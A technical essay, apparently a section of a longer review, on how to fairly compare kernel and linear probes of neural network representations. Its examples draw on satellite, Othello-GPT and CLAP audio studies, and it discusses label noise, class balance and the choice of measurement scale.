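Vinge, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) compared models' representations of satellite images in the benchmark *NeuCo-Bench*. From each representation, they predicted eight quantities, including cloud cover, biomass and the share of forest in an image, using a linear probe and small neural networks with one and two hidden layers. The nonlinear probes raised average R² by less than 0.06 for the best representations and by more for weaker ones, but the ranking of the models stayed nearly the same. Vinge and colleagues suggest that a more complex probe can compensate for a poor representation.

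The kernel probe may also compensate for a poor linear fit. The simplest baseline, which averages pixels and channels, had a linear R² of −0.51 on average and −2.29 for cloud cover. Always guessing the average would score about 0, and a linear probe with a strong enough penalty on its weights can do the same. The cloud task has only 1,140 images for 1,024 features, which makes overfitting likely. The probes also train for only 20 passes through the data, so some linear fits may not have converged. Weak representations also have more room to improve. The best model, TerraMind, had a linear R² of 0.66 and could improve by at most 0.34, while an older ResNet at 0.29 could improve by up to 0.71.

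The benchmark requires 1,024 numbers per image. It pads shorter representations with zeros, which add nothing to a weighted sum or a distance, so a representation of 384 numbers behaves as it did before and is still effectively narrower than one of 1,024. It shortens longer representations by averaging neighbouring pairs of features, which can destroy information.

In the same study, a linear probe on a model called Clay reached an R² of 0.45 using a special summary token and 0.59 using the average over all image patches. The choice of pooling changed R² by 0.13, more than twice what the best representations gained from a nonlinear probe.

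### Depth without a linear baseline

Mercier and Santin (2026), in *Differentiable Kernel Ridge Regression for Deep Learning Pipelines*, measured how well a kernel classifier performs at four depths of two image networks, the convolutional VGG-19 and a vision transformer. For each test image, they found the 100 nearest training images in the representation space and fitted a small kernel regression to them. The kernel's similarity falls exponentially with distance, not with squared distance as in the RBF kernel. They tested the method with 1,000 and with 50,000 training images.

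In both networks, the kernel usually did best with one or two of the top blocks removed and did worse on the last layer, especially in the transformer. Mercier and Santin suggest that the final layers are too specialised for the network's own classifier.

The experiment has no linear classifier at each depth, so it cannot show whether the gap shrinks towards the output. If the final layers discard information, a linear classifier could lose accuracy there as well. Width and feature scale also change with depth, and both affect which images count as nearest neighbours. Only one run used 50,000 images, so small differences between depths may be due to chance.

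In another experiment, Mercier and Santin compared a linear classifier, a small neural network and two kernel methods on one layer of a ResNet-18 as the number of labelled images increased. Repeating this comparison at every depth would show how the gap between the kernel and linear classifiers at each layer depends on the amount of data.

### A comparison that would support a ranking

The following design controls for most of these problems.

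1. Use the same inputs, labels, data split and pooling for every layer or model.
2. Standardise the features on the training data and project them onto the same number of principal components. Repeat this for several numbers, such as 20, 50 and 100, with and without whitening. Report the linear score on the full features as well, to show how much the projection loses.
3. Tune both classifiers separately at each layer with equally large searches. Centre the grid for gamma on that layer's own median distance, since the best value for one layer may be useless for another.
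4. Measure the gap at several training sizes, such as 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples. If two layers change places as the data grow, one of the kernel classifiers probably had too little data.
5. Run everything on networks of the same design with random weights, and report those gaps next to the trained ones.
6. Multiply the features by a random invertible matrix and repeat the whole procedure. The amount by which the gap changes shows how large a difference between layers could come from the coordinates alone.
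7. Calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the two gaps.

Comparing the gaps at two layers requires the standard error of their difference, because comparing their separate intervals is not enough. For each test example, let g be +1 if only the kernel classifier gets it right at the first layer, −1 if only the linear classifier does, and 0 otherwise. Let h be the same for the second layer. The difference between the gaps is the average of g − h, and its standard error is the standard deviation of g − h divided by √n, where n is the number of test examples.

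Suppose there are 2,000 test examples. At the first layer, only the kernel classifier is right on 200 and only the linear classifier is right on 80, a gap of 6 points. At the second layer the counts are 170 and 90, a gap of 4 points. If g and h, the per-example differences between the classifiers at the two layers, are uncorrelated, the difference between the gaps has a standard error of 1.15 points and a 95% interval from −0.3 to 4.3, so it is uncertain which layer has the larger gap. If their correlation is 0.5, because the kernel tends to help with the same examples at both layers, the interval narrows to between 0.4 and 3.6. In either case, the separate 95% intervals for the two gaps, 4.4 to 7.6 and 2.4 to 5.6, overlap.

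This interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of test examples. Resampling the training examples and refitting both classifiers would add the uncertainty from the training data. To rank two network designs rather than two particular networks, a researcher also has to train several networks of each design from different starting weights and compare their gaps. The two 64-number light-curve networks had gaps of 0.5 and 1.3 points, which suggests that training several networks may matter more than the size of the test set when differences are small.

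## Comparing tasks

Testing one network on several properties keeps the width and feature scale of the representation the same, which removes two of the problems with comparing layers. The gaps between kernel and linear classifiers are still hard to compare because a percentage point means different things on different tasks.

### Points, errors and odds

Suppose a kernel classifier raises accuracy from 60% to 70% on task A and from 95% to 99% on task B.

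| Scale | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in points | 10 | 4 |
| Share of the linear classifier's errors removed | 25% | 80% |
| Change in log-odds | 0.44 | 1.65 |

The error rate falls from 40% to 30% on task A and from 5% to 1% on task B. The log-odds of an accuracy p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so the log-odds on task B rise by ln(99) − ln(19) = 4.595 − 2.944 = 1.65.

Percentage points give every test example the same weight, which suits a user for whom every mistake matters equally. But they understate nonlinearity on easy tasks, where the linear classifier leaves few errors to correct. Error reduction adjusts for this, but using it means assuming that a curved boundary could in principle correct every error. That is false when some examples are inherently ambiguous, like the neutral sentences in the purity law.

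Using log-odds means assuming that accuracy reflects an underlying quantity, and that a step from 50% to 73% is as large as one from 95% to 98.1%. A network's features may not behave this way. Log-odds are also unstable when accuracy is near 100%. On 1,000 test examples, making one error instead of two raises them by 0.69, more than the gain on task A.

On other reasonable scales, the kernel's improvement is larger on task A. If chance accuracy is 50%, the kernel doubles the accuracy above chance on task A, from 10 points to 20, but raises it by only 9% on task B, from 45 points to 49.

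Psychologists have the same problem when they compare changes in test scores. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) argues that a response probability matters only as a measure of an underlying process, so conclusions depend on how the two are related. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with a 100 km drive, where going 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed is 40 km/h but only 14 minutes if it is 60 km/h.

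One accuracy gap stays larger than another on every increasing scale only if the scores cross. For two positive gaps, this means that the larger gap's range of accuracies has to contain the other's. For example, a gap from 60% to 90% is larger than one from 70% to 80% on any such scale. A positive gap also stays larger than a negative one. If two gaps are positive and neither range contains the other, as with tasks A and B, which gap is larger depends on the scale.

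The table gives the accuracies of Wheeler and colleagues' two SVMs on four tasks, all using the ResNet trained on the oxygen experiment. Each magnesium task involves three kinds of decay.

| Task | Linear | RBF | Points | Errors removed | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen, number of tracks | 70.1% | 78.2% | 8.1 | 27% | 0.42 |
| Boron, number of tracks | 62.7% | 68.9% | 6.2 | 17% | 0.28 |
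| Magnesium-21, kind of decay | 87.9% | 93.7% | 5.8 | 48% | 0.72 |
| Magnesium-20, kind of decay | 94.5% | 98.4% | 3.9 | 71% | 1.29 |

Magnesium-20 has the smallest gap in points and the largest on the other two scales. None of the four accuracy ranges overlap, so no ranking of these tasks holds on every scale. The number of tasks on which the kernel wins is the same on every scale, which is an advantage of the win rates that *SwordBench* reports. However, a count ignores the size of each gap.

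### Label noise

Suppose a fraction r of the labels in a two-class test set is wrong at random. A classifier's answer then counts as right if it is correct and the label is intact, or if it is incorrect and the label is flipped:

A′ = (1 − r)A + r(1 − A) = r + (1 − 2r)A.

The added r cancels when we subtract one accuracy from another, so the gap is multiplied by 1 − 2r. With 10% noise, accuracies of 70% and 90% become 66% and 82%, so a gap of 20 points becomes 16.

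Label noise shrinks the gap more on the other two scales. On task B, 10% noise lowers the linear classifier's measured accuracy from 95% to 86% and the kernel classifier's from 99% to 89.2%. The kernel now seems to remove 23% of the errors instead of 80%, and the change in log-odds falls from 1.65 to 0.30. If task A's labels are clean, A now has the larger gap on all three scales, although the network and both classifiers have not changed.

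Noise of this size occurs in standard data sets. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, examined CoLA, a set of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of 1,000 labels, and an earlier check with native speakers had found 13% disagreement. If these disagreements were random errors in the labels, a measured gap of 5 points would correspond to a true gap of 10 points at the 25% rate and 6.8 points at the 13% rate.

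However, the errors in CoLA's labels are probably not random. When a linear probe classified a sentence labeled grammatical as ungrammatical, the probe was usually right. The formula also holds both classifiers fixed, although noise in the training labels makes them worse. This noise probably hurts the kernel classifier more, since its boundary can bend around individual wrong labels.

How much label noise shrinks the AUC gap depends on class balance. Let θ be the share of examples labelled positive that really are positive, and θ′ the share of examples labelled negative that really are positive. A formula in *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) implies that noise multiplies the AUC gap by θ − θ′. With equal classes and 10% noise, this factor is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, the same as for accuracy. If only 10% of examples are positive, the same noise makes half of the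 positive labels wrong and the factor is 0.49, so the AUC gap roughly halves while the accuracy gap shrinks by only a fifth. The noise does not change which classifier is best, according to a result that *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits to Menon and colleagues.

### Class balance

If 95% of examples belong to one class, a classifier that always chooses that class is 95% accurate. The kernel classifier can then beat the linear classifier by more than 5 points only if the linear classifier is less than 95% accurate.

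Suppose the linear classifier learns nothing, while the kernel classifier correctly classifies 90% of positive examples and 99% of negative ones. With classes of equal size, their accuracies are 50% and 94.5%, a gap of 44.5 points. With 5% positives, the linear classifier gets 95% by always predicting "negative" and the kernel classifier gets 98.6%, a gap of 3.6 points. Balanced accuracy gives a gap of 44.5 points in both cases.

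The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification, is also fairly stable. In this example, the MCC gap is 0.89 with equal classes and 0.85 with 5% positives. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark for models of DNA, uses MCC to compare a linear probe with a small neural network on 13 tasks. Across 11 models, the network scored 0.011 higher on average. Averaging over tasks makes more sense with MCC than with accuracy, because tasks with rare classes could add very little to an average accuracy gap.

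Correcting for class imbalance makes the estimate of the gap less precise. If 5% of 1,000 test examples are positive, accuracy on positives is measured on 50 examples, so an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

### The number of classes and examples

Merging classes can create a gap between kernel and linear accuracy. In the artificial example with points at −2, 0 and +2, the gap is 25 percentage points only because the outer points share a class. If each location has its own class, a well-fitted linear classifier gets every point right and the gap is zero, even though the features are the same.

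Combining properties into finer classes can widen the accuracy gap between kernel and linear classifiers. Suppose a linear classifier predicts each of four yes-or-no properties with 90% accuracy and a kernel classifier predicts each with 95%. If a researcher combines the properties into 16 classes and the errors are independent, the accuracies become 0.9⁴ = 65.6% and 0.95⁴ = 81.5%. The gap grows from 5 points to 16, although the accuracy on each property has not changed.

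With more classes, a dataset of a given size also has fewer examples of each. A thousand examples provide 500 per class if there are two classes, but only 10 per class if there are a hundred. To isolate this effect, suppose each of two classes consists of 10 equally common clusters, scattered so that no hyperplane does better than chance. A kernel classifier with a high gamma classifies points correctly if its training set includes an example from their cluster, and is otherwise right half the time. With 10 training examples per class, the probability that a given cluster is missing from the training set is 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35, so the kernel classifier's accuracy is about 83%, 33 points above the linear classifier's 50%. With 50 per class, the gap is almost 50 points.

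Sample size may therefore explain part of the ranking in Wheeler and colleagues' results. The magnesium-20 data contain 34,579 events, 14 times as many as the oxygen data. The smallest oxygen class has 476 events.

Researchers can reduce these problems by drawing the same number of examples per class for every task. They can also vary each factor to measure how much it matters. Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 data sets and varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and the share of flipped labels from 0% to 50%. They were testing a different kind of probe, but the same design would work for kernel and linear classifiers.

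### Two labellings of an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on the moves of 20 million random games. The training data didn't include the board, but the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

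Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell from the model's 512-number representations whether each square was black, white or empty. The linear probe's error was at least 20.4% at every layer. At the seventh layer, it was 22.2%, compared with 1.7% for a small neural network probe, a gap of 20.5 points. In a model with random weights, the gap at that layer was only 2.5 points. They concluded that the trained model represented the board nonlinearly.

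Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same model with different labels. They labelled a disc "mine" if it had the current player's colour and "yours" if it had the opponent's. With the old labels, the best linear probe in their comparison reached 75.0% accuracy and the best nonlinear probe reached 98.7%. With the new labels, a linear probe reached 99.6%, so a nonlinear probe could gain at most 0.4 points. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reported linear accuracies between 90.8% and 99.5% for the new labels on a separately trained model, depending on the layer.

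The two labellings differ by a product. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 when the current player is black and −1 when the player is white. The disc's colour is then

c = m · t,

with +1 for black. If the model stores m and t along separate directions, reading c is the XOR problem, which a linear probe cannot solve. On moves by one player alone, t is constant and c is linear again. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, reports that a linear colour probe trained only on odd or only on even moves was indeed almost perfect.

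A rough calculation supports this explanation. About 53% of the squares are empty, so a probe that recognises every empty square and guesses the colour of the rest would get 53 + 47/2 = 76.5% right. The linear probes' best accuracies were 75.0% and 79.6% in the two studies, so they had learned little about colour. The empty squares also make the gap smaller than it would be on the occupied squares alone, where it would be about 50 points.

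The old result still holds for black and white labels. A monitor that had to detect black discs with one linear probe for all moves would fail. But the new labels weaken the gap as evidence of how the model itself represents the board.

A small gap alone does not make a labelling the right one. For any representation, the property "lies on the positive side of this hyperplane" has a gap of zero, even if it is meaningless. Other evidence supports the "mine or yours" labelling. The rules of Othello are the same for both players, so the legal moves don't change if every disc switches colour and the player to move switches too. The model can therefore predict legal moves without working out which discs are black. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads, the parts of the model that gather information from earlier moves, that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

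Interventions distinguish the two labellings less clearly. Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc in the model's representation by adding a "mine" or "yours" direction, then compared the model's predicted moves with those legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, against 2.72 without the intervention. Li and colleagues' method, which repeatedly adjusts the representation until the nonlinear black-or-white probe's output changes, averaged 0.12 errors. Both labellings were good enough to control the model, though the linear method needed only one addition at each layer.

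Nanda and colleagues doubt that there is always one natural labelling. They imagine a network that computes gravity and stores the square of a distance. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of its square, which is what Newton's law uses. For explaining how the network computes, the better label is the quantity its later layers use. Interventions and studies of the network's components can help identify that quantity. A user who needs the distance itself still has good reason to measure the gap between kernel and linear classifiers for distance.

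### Acoustic attributes in CLAP

Martel and colleagues' July 2026 study of the audio model CLAP compares reverberation time, loudness, spectral centroid and relative pitch. The table gives the kernel probe's R² minus the linear probe's for three of these four attributes.

| Recordings | Reverberation | Loudness | Relative pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | +0.04 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Single notes | +0.14 | +0.08 | +0.12 |
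| Speech | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.12 |
| Unmastered mixes | −0.02 | +0.16 | +0.34 |
| Mastered songs | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.06 |

For the spectral centroid, the gap was 0.42 on single notes and more than 1.8 on speech. Martel and colleagues conclude that CLAP stores the centroid nonlinearly and the other three attributes approximately linearly.

But relative pitch is the same quantity as the centroid on a different scale:

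relative pitch = 12 · log₂(centroid / 440 Hz).

On speech, the kernel probe predicted both about equally well, with an R² of 0.89 for the centroid and 0.87 for relative pitch. The linear probe had an R² of 0.75 for relative pitch and below −1 for the centroid. Taking the logarithm cannot explain a difference this large. Based on the errors on relative pitch, pitch in these recordings has an estimated standard deviation of about 6 semitones, and over that range hertz and semitones are close to proportional. If the values are roughly normally distributed, the linear probe's pitch predictions, rescaled to hertz, would have an R² of about 0.7 for the centroid. The gap between the kernel and linear probes on the centroid would then be about 0.2 instead of more than 1.8.

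The linear probe for the centroid was therefore badly fitted, probably because of the units. Martel and colleagues trained it with AdamW, an optimiser that changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, here 0.001, at each step. On speech, the maximum of 100 passes through the data is about 13,800 steps, so no weight could move much further than 14, while the targets were hundreds or thousands of hertz. They mention no rescaling of the targets. The linear R² for the centroid fell below −1 only on the three smallest data sets, which allow the fewest steps. The kernel probe is fitted by solving its equations exactly, so it has no such limit.

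The loudness results fit this explanation. The linear probe had an R² of 0.34 when it was trained on 8,400 mastered songs and 0.89 when it was trained on 210,000. An exact least-squares fit with 512 features should reach about 0.88 with 8,400 examples. For reverberation, where the targets lie between 0 and 2 seconds, the linear probe came within 0.03 of its final R² with only 4,200 examples.

This also casts doubt on the large gaps for loudness and pitch on the unmastered mixes, which had only about 27,000 training clips. Which of the two tasks has the larger gap also depends on the scale. The gap for pitch is twice the gap for loudness in R², but the kernel removed 67% of the unexplained variance for loudness and only 53% for pitch.

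The mastered songs give the fairest comparison, because the linear probe had stopped improving with more data. On these songs, the gaps between the kernel and linear probes differ by at most 0.03 across the three attributes, while the R² for relative pitch had a standard deviation between runs of up to 0.04, depending on the data set. Fixing gamma at 1 adds uncertainty, since a kernel width that suits pitch may not suit reverberation. These results do not support a ranking of the three attributes.

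The conclusion that reverberation, loudness and relative pitch are largely linear on most of the data sets still holds, because a poorly fitted linear probe can only understate how linear they are. So does the finding that no probe could predict loudness from the representations of three other audio models, MERT, Wav2Vec2 and WavLM-Large, which remove differences in loudness as they process a recording. The linear probe's R² was about 0 and the kernel probe's was between −0.29 and −0.50. The gap was clearly negative even though the representations did not contain loudness, because the kernel probe, with its fixed settings, had fitted noise.
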